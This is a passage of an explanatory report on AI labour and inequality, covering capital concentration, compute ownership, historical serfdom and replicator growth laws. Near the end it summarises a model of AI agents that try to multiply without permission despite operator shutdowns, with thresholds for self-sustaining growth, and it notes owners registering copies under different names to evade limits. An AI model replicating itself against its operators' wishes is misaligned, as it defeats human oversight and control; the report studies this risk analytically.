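The most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household consumes exactly its wage. If AI workers push human wages close to zero, as the previous section explained they might, those other households have almost nothing to live on.

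Becker's proof did not show that an economy would ever reach this state. Later work found that when households make decisions at fixed intervals, such as once a year, the economy can cycle or behave chaotically, and even the most patient household can run out of capital repeatedly. In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in Ramsey's own version, where time runs continuously, the most patient household always owns everything after some finite time, and that the economy then settles towards Becker's steady state.

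Differences in patience can take centuries to produce a large gap in wealth. In a common version of the model, people who live off their capital spend a fraction of it each year equal to their rate of impatience. If one owner's rate is 3% and another's is 5%, the ratio of their fortunes doubles about every 35 years, so fortunes that start equal would take about 350 years to reach a thousand to one. This holds at any interest rate, as long as both owners earn the same one. Human owners die over such periods, and their heirs may be spendthrifts. A company, a trust or an AI could stay patient for much longer.

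The return on capital may also stop falling if robots can replace workers. The less patient owners could then keep getting richer while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. This is the second of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted, in which a group survives but becomes insignificant.

### Which investors markets select

A patient investor who keeps making bad bets can still fall behind. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied investors who all save the same fraction of their wealth but invest it differently. In their model, the investors' own trades set the prices, so a strategy that attracts more wealth raises the prices of the assets it invests in most.

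Suppose AI companies do well in 60% of years and badly in 40%. An investor can buy a claim that pays $1 in good years or one that pays $1 in bad years, and each costs 50 cents. One investor bets everything on a good year each year. They double their money in a good year and lose it all in a bad one. Their wealth grows by 20% a year on average, but they have only a 0.6% chance of having any left after ten years. Another investor always splits their money equally and never gains or loses anything. A third puts 60% into good years and 40% into bad ones, matching the true odds. Their wealth rises by 20% in good years and falls by 20% in bad ones, so it grows by about 2% a year in the long run.

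The third investor follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. As investors who use the rule own more of the market, their trades push the prices towards 60 and 40 cents, and anyone who splits their money differently then falls behind. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a later finding in this research that, once the rule sets the market's prices, wealth invested by it grows faster than under any rival strategy. Further research modelled investors who choose how much to save. In markets where investors can bet on every possible outcome, those with accurate beliefs win if everyone is equally patient, but enough patience can make up for poor forecasts. In other markets, investors with mistaken beliefs can survive.

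No one has to intend this result. In their survey *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) quote the economist Armen Alchian's observation that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning led to them. An AI that invested well by accident would grow just as fast as one that made the same investments in order to take over the market.

### "Capital in the 22nd Century" and its critics

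Trammell and Patel combine these ideas into a forecast. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Owners of capital have historically received 20–40% of income in developed countries. Once robots can do all the work, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, and the owners' share can rise towards 100%.

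Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth is today. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and they estimate well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income figure on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63. Trammell and Patel suggest that inequality might settle at a level such as 0.95 if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return.

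Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because some people will save more than others and because the rich can access better investments. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start richest, save most, follow something like the Kelly rule and can commit themselves or their heirs to continuing. They see a steeply progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent this.

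Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the owners' share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in every task, a 100% share would require capital to accumulate forever. People keep investing only if the return covers both their impatience and the machines' loss of value. If impatience is 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, investors would need a 33% annual return on each new machine, however many already existed. Accumulation might therefore stop with owners receiving 70% or 80% of income.

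Much of that 30% comes from the arrival of better machines, though, which also let the same savings buy more computing power. The obstacle is therefore probably smaller than Albrecht's figure suggests. Either way, owners would receive a far larger share of the economy's income than they do now.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger while people still work. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they save less when taxed. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would slow growth, but think it worthwhile if the aim is to limit inequality. Others would tax consumption or land. Mowshowitz thinks even a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy, if people could still collect it.

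However, Imas raises the possibility that people will go on paying for human doctors, teachers and performers because they value the human contact, which would return some of the owners' income to workers. In one of his experiments, people bidding real money for a unique art print offered much more if it was made by a person rather than an AI. They offered far less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference to their bids for AI-made prints.

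Trammell takes this possibility seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He gives an example in which people's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human workers only one. But if the amount of human-made goods stays at 1 while the amount of machine-made goods grows, consumers tire of machine-made goods. The share of spending that goes to human work rises from 12% when the amount of machine-made goods is 2 to 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10. A mild preference for human work could therefore keep workers' share of income high even if machines could do everything else.

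Trammell still expects workers' share to fall towards zero in the long run, because some people never get enough of what capital can buy, such as a longer life or a philanthropic project that could always be bigger. These people would save more than everyone else, and even one of them could eventually push the owners' share to 100%. In the interview with Patel, Imas answered that rich industrialists have usually ended up spending their money on building libraries. Trammell thinks the exceptions failed to take over in the past because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money.

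The deepest disagreement is over Trammell and Patel's assumptions. Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows if people remain the main owners of capital and governments keep enforcing property rights without limit, but he doubts both conditions. A later section discusses whether anyone could enforce property rights against far more capable AIs.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

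The companies that use the chips are a somewhat different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, measured by the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
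| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The effective number of users among these five developers is about 4.5, so none dominates the group. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The computing power OpenAI uses grew about 17-fold in two years, even though the company owns very little hardware. A developer can evidently expand quickly by renting hardware, but it then pays rent on nearly all of the added computing power.

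Ownership is also less clear-cut than the 71% figure makes it look, because outside investors own part of some data centres and others serve as security for loans. Epoch AI generally credits such chips to the technology company that runs them, although some of the income goes to investors and lenders. The five companies belong to their shareholders. In 2023, by Trammell and Patel's figures, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares that households held, and the poorer half owned 1%. Anyone can buy shares in Google, so the rent from its chips could reach many people, but most people own too few shares to receive much of it.

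### Unequal access to agents

Wealth also determines how many copies a person can put to work. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. These advantages reinforce each other. A large company can use its private data to build better agents, which attract more customers and so bring in more data. It can also afford to run far more agents than a small rival.

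Malthusian competition would make agents cheap enough for almost anyone to run one, but the number each person could run would still be proportional to their wealth. At $2 an hour, someone spending $50,000 a year could run about three copies continuously, while someone spending $50 billion could run nearly three million. Before AI, the richer person would have had to find and manage millions of willing people to get a workforce that size.

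Sharp and colleagues see a possible counterweight in tasks where extra capability soon stops helping. One competent agent can fill in a benefits form or compare prices about as well as a thousand can. In lawsuits, marketing and hacking, however, the outcome often depends on how much one side spends compared with the other. Trammell calls the goods and services used in such rivalries "contest goods", and notes that people may keep spending heavily on them however cheap they become. If agents are cheap, both sides in a lawsuit can hire more of them, but the richer side can still hire more than the other.

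## Inequality and elite power in farming societies near subsistence

For most of recorded history, most people farmed and lived not far above subsistence. Ricardo's theory of rent implies that landlords in such an economy gain as the population grows. Records from a few dozen of these societies let us check how much their elites took and whether crowded land made elites more powerful.

### How unequal a poor society can be

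The Gini coefficient, often written as a percentage, is the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. A poor society's Gini cannot get near 100%, because people with no income die. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, imagine 100 people, 99 of whom live on a subsistence income of 10 units. If total income is 1,050 units, only 60 are left for the hundredth person, and the Gini is 4.7%. If total income rises to 2,000 and the 99 still get 10 each, the hundredth person gets 1,010 and the Gini is 49.5%. The hundredth person takes the whole surplus in both cases, and the Gini is higher in the second because the surplus is larger.

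Now let a be average income divided by subsistence income. If a tiny elite takes everything above subsistence, the other people are almost 100% of the population and receive 1/a of the income. The Gini is the difference between those two shares, so

highest feasible Gini = 1 − 1/a = (a − 1)/a

The highest feasible Gini equals the share of total income above subsistence, so it is 50% when average income is twice subsistence and 80% when it is five times subsistence. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson call the curve of this maximum against average income the inequality possibility frontier. They divide a society's actual Gini by the highest feasible one to get its inequality extraction ratio, which is 100% if the elite leaves everyone else at bare subsistence.

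### What the records show

Milanovic and colleagues applied these measures to 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. Most of their data came from social tables, which list a society's classes, from paupers to lords, with the size and average income of each. The researchers set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Average incomes in the sample ranged from 1.5 to 6.8 times that amount.

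The Ginis ranged from 24.5% in China in 1880 to 63.7% in Chile in 1861. Their average was 45.7%, only a little above the 41.1% average for the countries now in the same territories. The extraction ratios differed much more, averaging 77% in the old societies and 44% in the modern ones. Elites in the old societies took most of the surplus above subsistence, but their Ginis were only moderate because that surplus was so small.

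*How rich were the rich* (Milanovic 2024) expanded the collection to 53 social tables and used newer estimates of average income. The last column of this table gives extraction ratios from the 2024 study, and the other columns give the 2011 figures.

| Society | Average income ÷ subsistence | Gini | Highest feasible Gini | Extraction ratio (2011) | Extraction ratio (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
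| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 39% | 53% | 75% | 50% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 37% | 53% | 69% | 38% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 49% | 43% | 113% | 54% |
| New Spain (Mexico), about 1790 | 2.5 | 64% | 60% | 106% | 83% |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 52% | 85% | 61% | 57% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 25% | 44% | 55% | 36% |
| Kenya, 1914 | 1.5 | 33% | 34% | 97% | 65% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 32% | 67% | 48% | 40% |

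A ratio above 100% means either that the data are wrong or that some people were starving. In 2011 the three economists thought starvation was plausible for Mughal India and New Spain, which were notoriously exploitative. But the 2024 figures for Mughal India imply an average income of about 3.5 times subsistence instead of 1.8. This difference accounts for most of the ratio's fall from 113% to 54%.

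The 53 newer ratios average about 56%, so the gap between old and modern societies is probably much smaller than it looked in 2011. The modern ratios would hardly change with better income data, because the highest feasible Gini in a rich country is close to 100%.

Other work suggests that the old Ginis are too low. A social table treats every farmer as having the average farmer's income. Modalsli (2011), in *Inequality and growth in the very long run*, assumed instead that incomes varied within each class about as much as they do within occupations today. That raised the Roman Gini from 36% to 62%, above the 53% ceiling, which would put many Romans below subsistence. A class can stay below subsistence for a long time if people keep falling into it. Modalsli cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of pre-industrial England, in which poor families on average failed to replace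 themselves and children of the rich moved down to take their places.

Even a correct Gini would be a poor guide to who had power. China in 1880 has the lowest Gini in the 2024 collection, yet its richest 1% received 21% of all income. The Gini is low because the table lists 98% of the population as one class with the same small income. The richest 1% received only 6% of all income in England in 1290 and 45% in the Moscow region in 1811.

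Milanovic also classified the main source of the richest class's wealth in each society as land, control of the government, commercial capital or membership of a conquering nation. Skill or superior enterprise was not the main source in any of them.

### Whether crowding strengthens landlords

In *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies*, Milanovic used 41 social tables and found that extraction ratios were lower where population was denser and higher in colonies. If population pressure decided who got the surplus, elites should instead have extracted the most in densely populated societies.

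In a blog post, *What's with population density* (2019), Milanovic offered two explanations for why rulers tended to take less in denser societies. They may have feared being overthrown by the crowds they lived among. Louis XIV, for example, moved his court to Versailles after a revolt in Paris, and the tsars felt safer outside St Petersburg. Alternatively, populations may have grown denser because rulers took less, since people who keep more of their harvest can raise more children. Milanovic could not tell which explanation was right, and the second would mean that density does not itself restrain rulers.

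From 1347 the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people but left the land intact, so labour became scarce in both west and east. Serfdom legally bound peasants to an estate and made them work for its lord. By 1500 it had declined in most of western Europe, but in much of central and eastern Europe it survived and became harsher, a change historians call the second serfdom.

Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right*, describe serfdom in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament gave landlords the right to demand more unpaid labour and restrict migration. A serf needed the lord's permission even to move to another village on the same estate. Other landlords had to return runaways, and the authorities could punish a runaway's relatives. The landlords put down a serf uprising in 1680 with the state's help. Some forced labour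 lasted until 1848.

The comparison between east and west is imperfect. The plague hit the more urbanised west harder, as *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* notes, and many of the harshest eastern laws came a century or more later. Still, scarce labour did not guarantee that workers would become freer.

### Domar on free land and forced labour

One reason is that when labor is scarce, workers can bargain for more, but landlords also gain more from using force. The economist Evsey Domar set out the landlords' side in a 1970 paper. An earlier version, *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969), argues that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can.

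Suppose a family can grow 100 bushels on unclaimed land and needs 50 to live. No family will work for a landlord for less than 100 bushels, so a landlord has nothing left after paying his workers. Such a country will consist of family farms, as the American North largely did. If the government forbids peasants to leave, the landlord can take 50 bushels from each family. Once population growth has used up the free land, peasants have to accept low pay or high rents, and landlords can live well without restricting anyone's movement.

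Domar's main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates. But its conquests along the Volga opened up better land, and peasants left for it. Great lords could attract the remaining peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. The soldiers could not compete and wanted peasants stopped from moving. The state needed its soldiers, so it gradually restricted peasants' movement. As late as the nineteenth century, Russian society ranked landowners by how many male peasants they owned rather than by how much land.

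The theory also explains when owning people stops being worthwhile. Suppose a free labourer produces 20 bushels more than a slave but costs 50 bushels more. A landlord who cares only about profit keeps the slave. If crowding lowers wages until the free labourer costs only 5 bushels more, the landlord profits more by hiring free workers. In a Malthusian economy, Domar wrote, slaves "become free provided they stay poor". Their former masters lose nothing, because land is now the valuable asset.

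Domar admitted that his theory could not explain why serfdom failed to return to England after the Black Death. He guessed that the plague had emptied some estates more than others. Landlords who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates, so landlords as a group did not press the government hard enough to tie peasants down.

### Brenner and his critics

Other historians, including Michael Postan and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued instead that labour scarcity after the plague helped peasants gain freedom, because they could find vacant farms or work in towns. Their theory explains what happened in England but does not easily explain Bohemia, while the reverse is true of Domar's.

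The historian Robert Brenner, in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), rejected population as the explanation for either outcome. The same fall in population had opposite results, so he looked instead at how well peasants and lords could organise against each other. In much of the west, villages had a long history of defending common rights together. In the east, lords had led the settlement of new land, and Brenner thought villages there had less experience of joint resistance. He also pointed to differences within the west, where French peasants kept much of the land but most English land ended up with large landlords, who rented it to commercial farmers.

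Postan and John Hatcher replied that Brenner had caricatured them, since they had never treated population as the only cause. Heide Wunder disputed Brenner's claim that eastern villages were weak. If Wunder was right, Brenner's general point about power could still hold, but his explanation for the difference between east and west would lose its main support.

Klein and colleagues tested Domar's idea by comparing villages in Bohemia in 1757, which all had the same laws and the same kind of landlord. Where there was more land per worker, landlords extracted more forced labour. The effect was modest when measured in human working time and much larger when the measure included the draught animals that serfs had to bring. Scarce labour therefore seems to encourage coercion where landlords already have the power to coerce. Klein and colleagues accept that politics may still explain most of the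 difference between countries.

### Turchin on elites that multiply

Peter Turchin argues that a Malthusian economy can eventually split its elite into factions. *Secular Cycles* (2009), which he wrote with the historian Sergey Nefedov, describes a sequence lasting two or three centuries. As the population grows, wages fall and rents rise. Landowning families prosper and have more surviving children, and rich commoners join the elite. There are then too many people with elite expectations for the available estates and offices, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Those who lose out form factions and recruit angry commoners, just when the state is running out of money.

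Turchin later expressed the pressure on a state as a product:

political stress = popular discontent × elite competition × state financial distress

Because the terms are multiplied together, doubling all three makes the stress eight times as great, and a very low value for any one of them keeps the total low. Poverty alone is therefore not enough to bring down a state with a united elite and a full treasury.

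In Turchin and Nefedov's account of England, the Black Death killed a larger share of the peasants than of the nobility, which left too few peasants to support the nobles at their previous standard of living. War in France gave the surplus nobles an income for a while. England lost that war in 1453, and within two years its nobles were fighting each other in the Wars of the Roses.

Critics object that this evidence is thin and easy to fit to the theory. The book covers eight cycles in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. Nobody counted elites consistently over such periods, so Turchin and Nefedov rely on indirect measures, such as buried coin hoards as a sign of unrest. A researcher who already knows when a state collapsed has a lot of freedom in choosing the indicators and the start of each cycle. In 2010, Turchin predicted that political instability in the United States would peak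 around 2020. This was a real test, but one success cannot distinguish his theory from others that also predicted trouble.

Comparisons between empires give some support to the broader link between extraction and instability. *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires* (Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, 2025) estimates extraction ratios of 69% for Rome around AD 165, 80% for Han China around AD 2 and 89% for the Aztec Empire around 1492. Rome was at peace internally. China would soon enter almost two decades of rebellion and civil war, during which great landowning families defeated an emperor's attempt to redistribute land. Some of the most heavily exploited Aztec provinces joined the Spanish invaders. The comparison covers only three empires, and famines and foreign invasion also played a part, so Alfani and colleagues call their argument about collapse speculative.

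### What carries over to copied workers

The frontier can also be calculated for the small economy in the previous section. Suppose a handful of people own all its chips, energy sites and model weights, and count each copy as a member of the population. When chips are scarce, running the copies costs $8,000 of the $24,000 that customers spend each hour, so average income is three times subsistence and the Gini is about 67%. The Gini falls to 50% when chips become plentiful and to 33% when the free model catches up. The extraction ratio stays at 100% because the same few people still own everything and take all income above the copies' running costs. Measured inequality halves because a larger share of the spending goes on power and hardware.

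Domar's reasoning about ownership also applies to AI models. Owning serfs is profitable when labour is scarce, but not once workers are plentiful. Similarly, owning a superior model is profitable at first but earns nothing once an equally good one is free.

AI copies would lack much of what gave peasants bargaining power. Russian peasants could flee to the Volga and live off the land, but a copy that leaves one data centre needs another to run in. Peasants could also slow down or refuse to work, and landlords could not easily replace them. England's population took more than two centuries to recover from the Black Death. If an accident wiped out half the copies of a model but spared the hardware, operators could restore them from the model file within hours. If it destroyed chips instead, the remaining chips would become more valuable, and their owners would collect the gain.

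Turchin's mechanism of elite overproduction probably applies less well to companies that own data centres. Noble families divided their estates among heirs or had to find positions for younger sons, whereas a company can keep its data centres for a century and has no heirs to provide for. Companies can still fight over a limited number of dominant positions, but nothing in a Malthusian economy makes the number of companies grow as the number of noble families did.

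The need for human soldiers may be the most important difference. Rulers had to share the surplus with the people who protected it, and those people could change sides. In Domar's account, the Russian state bound peasants to the land because it depended on an army of landholders, with more than 300,000 men reportedly under arms in one sixteenth-century war. Rome spent about two-thirds of its public budget on its military. Alfani and colleagues estimate that a legionary's household had about three-quarters more income per head than the largest class of commoners.

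Colonies give some idea of what happens when rulers depend less on the people they rule. In 1914, Europeans were about 0.12% of Kenya's population and were backed by an imperial army. Kenya's extraction ratio rose from 65% in 1914 to 80% in 1927, one of the highest in the 2024 collection. Colonial rulers still needed soldiers, and they recruited many of them locally. An elite whose weapons and police were also AI copies would not have to pay soldiers, but it would depend on whoever could command or stop those copies.

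## How the growth law decides between one winner and many survivors

Whoever owns or controls the fastest-growing lineage of AI workers could gain at the expense of everyone else. Differences in growth would therefore matter more than they did among medieval labourers, where it made little difference to a landlord which families had the most children. Whether slower lineages survive depends on how a lineage's growth changes with its size.

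### How shares shift under exponential growth

A lineage grows exponentially if each copy leads to new copies at a constant rate, however many there already are. If lineage A grows at rate a and lineage B at rate b, then after a time t

B ÷ A = (B₀ ÷ A₀) × e^((b − a)t)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. Only the difference between the growth rates affects the ratio. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, point out that this also holds from moment to moment when the rates vary. At any instant, the ratio changes in proportion to the current difference.

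Suppose A has 990 copies and doubles every 33 days, while B has 10 copies and doubles every 30 days. In 330 days A doubles ten times and B eleven times, so the ratio of B's copies to A's doubles. That ratio starts at 1 to 99, so B needs about 6.6 of these doublings, or six years, to catch up. After another six years, B has 99% of the population.

The effective number of lineages rises from 1.02 to 2 over the first six years and falls back to 1.02 over the next six. Someone who measured concentration in year six would find two lineages of equal size, even though B would hold nearly everything six years later.

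Hardware would run out long before then. In six years A would double 66 times, multiplying its numbers by almost 10²⁰, while the capacity to run AI agents would increase less than 10,000-fold if it kept growing 4.6-fold a year. If there were room for 100 million copies, the two lineages would fill it in about 18 months, and B would then make up only 3% of the population. From then on, B could gain share only by displacing A.

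How fast one lineage displaces the other depends on how the limit works. If operators make room by switching off the same fraction of each lineage every day, both growth rates fall by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same and B still draws level in six years. But if expensive hardware slows both lineages' copying by the same proportion, the difference shrinks too. If the total population grew 4.6-fold a year, B would need about another 23 years to draw level.

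If nobody switches off copies or adds hardware, the shares stop changing and B stays at 3%. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) makes this point about the logistic equation, the standard model of a population that levels off at a limit. Lineages with different growth rates can all survive in that model because they all stop growing once the space is full. The halt in growth is unlikely to protect A for long, since an AI agent's session can end within hours and its operator can then give the hardware to B.

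### Three growth laws

Some things that copy themselves grow more slowly than exponentially. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made a short piece of DNA that copied itself by holding two smaller pieces together until they joined. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) explains that the new strand tends to stick to the old one, and neither can make another copy until they separate. The fraction stuck in pairs rises with the number of strands, so four times as many strands make new ones only twice as fast.

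In 1989 the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his colleague Irina Gladkih showed that this kind of growth changes the outcome of selection. They built on earlier work by Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, who had studied exponential and faster growth. The general law is

dx/dt = k xᵖ

where x is the size of a lineage, k is its efficiency at copying, and p is how strongly its growth depends on its size. The DNA strands have p = ½, and exponential growth has p = 1.

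To study competition for a fixed amount of room, let x be a lineage's share of the population and remove copies of every lineage at the same rate φ:

dx/dt = k xᵖ − φx

The removal rate φ is the sum of k xᵖ over all lineages, which keeps the shares adding up to 1. Each copy makes new ones at the rate k xᵖ⁻¹, which is the lineage's total rate k xᵖ divided by its share x. A lineage gains share when its rate per copy is above φ, the average for the whole population.

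Suppose A starts with 90% of the population and k = 1, while B starts with 10% and k = 2.

| | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New copies per copy of A at the start | 1.05 | 1 | 0.9 |
| New copies per copy of B at the start | 6.32 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B's final share | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Final effective number of lineages | 1.47 | 1 | 1 |

With p = ½, a lineage's copies are more productive when the lineage is rarer. B grows quickly at first, but its copies become less productive as it spreads, while A's become more productive as it shrinks. At 80% and 20%, copies of both lineages make new ones at a rate of 2.24, and the shares stop changing. The shares settle at these values from any starting point where both lineages are present.

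With p = 1, each copy of B is always twice as productive as a copy of A, so B takes over. With p = 2, each copy becomes more productive as its lineage spreads. B has a higher k but starts with too few copies, so it dies out. To survive, B would have needed a starting share above one third, or a k more than nine times A's.

Szathmáry later called these outcomes "survival of everybody" (p below 1), "survival of the fittest" (p = 1) and "survival of the common" (p above 1). In *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017), Kamimura and Kaneko call the last one "survival of the first", because a lineage that gets a head start is usually the most common.

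Growth above p = 1 occurs when copies need each other to multiply. The mathematician Vito Volterra argued in 1938 that animals that must find a mate should, at least in theory, increase faster than exponentially, because mates are easier to find in a larger population. Another example is the hypercycle, a proposed ring of molecules in which each type helps the next copy itself. According to *Hypercycle*, once one ring has won, even a more efficient rival is very unlikely to replace it. Eigen and Schuster thought this could explain how one genetic code became fixed.

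For p below 1, the final ratio of the two lineages is

B ÷ A = (k_B ÷ k_A)^(1/(1−p))

If B's k is 10% higher than A's, B ends up with 55% of the population when p = ½ and 72% when p = 0.9. When p = 0.99, B has almost 14,000 copies for each of A's. In a population of 10,000, A would then have less than one copy, so it would be extinct. Szathmáry makes the same point about finite populations in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest*. Growth therefore has to be some way below exponential before it protects a much weaker lineage.

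### When slower growth protects weak lineages

Growth below p = 1 protects a lineage only if the slowdown depends on that lineage's own numbers. Meszéna and Szathmáry compare two versions of the DNA example. If strands pair only with their own type, a rare type has few partners to get stuck to, so it grows faster than a common one. If every type pairs with every other, crowding slows them all equally and rarity gives no advantage. The total population still grows slower than exponentially, but the more efficient type wins.

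*The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, by Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), shows that even self-limited lineages can die out. Real strands have a maximum copying rate. Once a type is so rare that its strands hardly ever pair up, further losses do not make it grow any faster, and it goes extinct if its maximum rate is below the rate at which the system removes strands. The formula k xᵖ⁻¹ does not include this maximum. When p is below 1, it implies that a copy's productivity rises without limit as its lineage shrinks to nothing, so no lineage could die out.

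Kovács and colleagues also found that a single exponential grower can dominate a community of self-limited ones. Suppose A copies faster than B while A is rare, but slows down as it grows until, at 1,000 copies, it grows only as fast as B. B's growth rate does not depend on its numbers. If there is room for 2,000 copies in total, each lineage ends up with 1,000. If there is room for a million, A still has 1,000 and B has 999,000, because A's growth rate would fall below B's if A became any larger. A is then a tiny minority, and a run of bad luck could eliminate it.

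Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry have proposed deliberately creating self-limitation by changing how banks calculate interest. At 5% compound interest, any deposit grows 148-fold in a century. If the interest were instead proportional to the deposit raised to the power 0.95, one euro would grow 87-fold and a billion euros only 5.5-fold. People could evade the rule by splitting a fortune among many accounts, and von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry ask whether preventing this would require a European tax number to link the accounts. Owners could similarly evade a limit on the growth of large AI lineages if they could register copies of one model under different names.

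### A threshold created by collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, studied the opposite effect, in which agents multiply faster when there are more of them. Their model describes AI agents that try to enlarge their own population without permission. During each period, lasting a time τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because operators shut them down. If agents work alone, each attempt succeeds with probability q and adds κ agents on average, so

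τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where N is the number of agents. The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below, whatever its size.

If the agents collaborate, they make one joint attempt in each period. A success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and its probability s depends on how many agents take part:

τ dN/dt = N(κs(N) − μ)

Crawley and Tanaka derive s(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree takes several times as much work as the last, but resolves a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. If useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then

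s(N) = 1 − (1 − s₀)(N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

Here s₀ is the success rate measured with N₀ agents, and β is the gain from collaboration. Setting additions equal to losses gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − s₀) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population then reduces the failure rate by about 2.4%, which puts the threshold at 463 agents. The table shows the expected change per period if, for example, a success adds one agent for every two existing ones and the population loses 10% of its agents each period.

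| Agents | Chance of success | Change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5% |
| 463 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | +9% |

Growth eventually becomes exponential, because the success rate cannot rise above 100%. In this example the maximum growth rate is 40% per period, and even a population of a million agents grows far more slowly than that.

Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee. He and E. S. Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

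Crawley and Tanaka intend the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. It assumes that the mix of agents stays the same, that the fraction lost does not rise as the population becomes more noticeable, and that the agents never run short of resources. The threshold is also very sensitive to β, falling from 463 agents to 86 when β doubles from 0.035 to 0.07.

The threshold also depends on how useful work grows with the number of agents. If useful work grows as N^0.72, because agents duplicate some of each other's work, the threshold is 1,714. If a communication bottleneck makes useful work level off, the threshold is about 550, but no population can grow if β is below about 0.026. If crowding eventually reduces the total work done, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents.

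The model has only one population, but it suggests what could happen with two lineages that each collaborate only with their own copies. With the numbers in the table, a lineage of 1,000 would grow by about 1% per period, while an equally capable lineage of 300 would shrink. A newcomer whose 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10% would also shrink, because it would need about 90 agents to sustain itself. As with p = 2, an early start could matter more than greater ability. If the lineages pooled their discoveries, the smaller ones would also benefit from the combined size.

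### How chance removes lineages

Lineages can disappear even when none has an advantage. Suppose every generation has N copies, each made by copying a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Some members are chosen several times and others not at all. About 37% of the original copies leave no successors in the next generation, and a lineage that has died out cannot return. Biologists call this neutral drift.

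Smadbeck and Stumpf (2016), in *Coalescent models for developmental biology and the spatio-temporal dynamics of growing tissues*, explain that in this model it takes about 2N generations on average until the whole population descends from one original copy. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of several population sizes. Many lineages disappeared in the first few generations, and nearly all runs had only one lineage left within 5N generations.

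A lineage's chance of taking over equals its starting share. *Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* gives the classic formula for how long it takes, on average, until a lineage with starting share f has either taken over or died out. In this model the time in generations is

T = −2N [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)]

With 1,000 copies, it takes about 1,390 generations if the lineage starts with half the population, but only about 110 if it starts with 1%.

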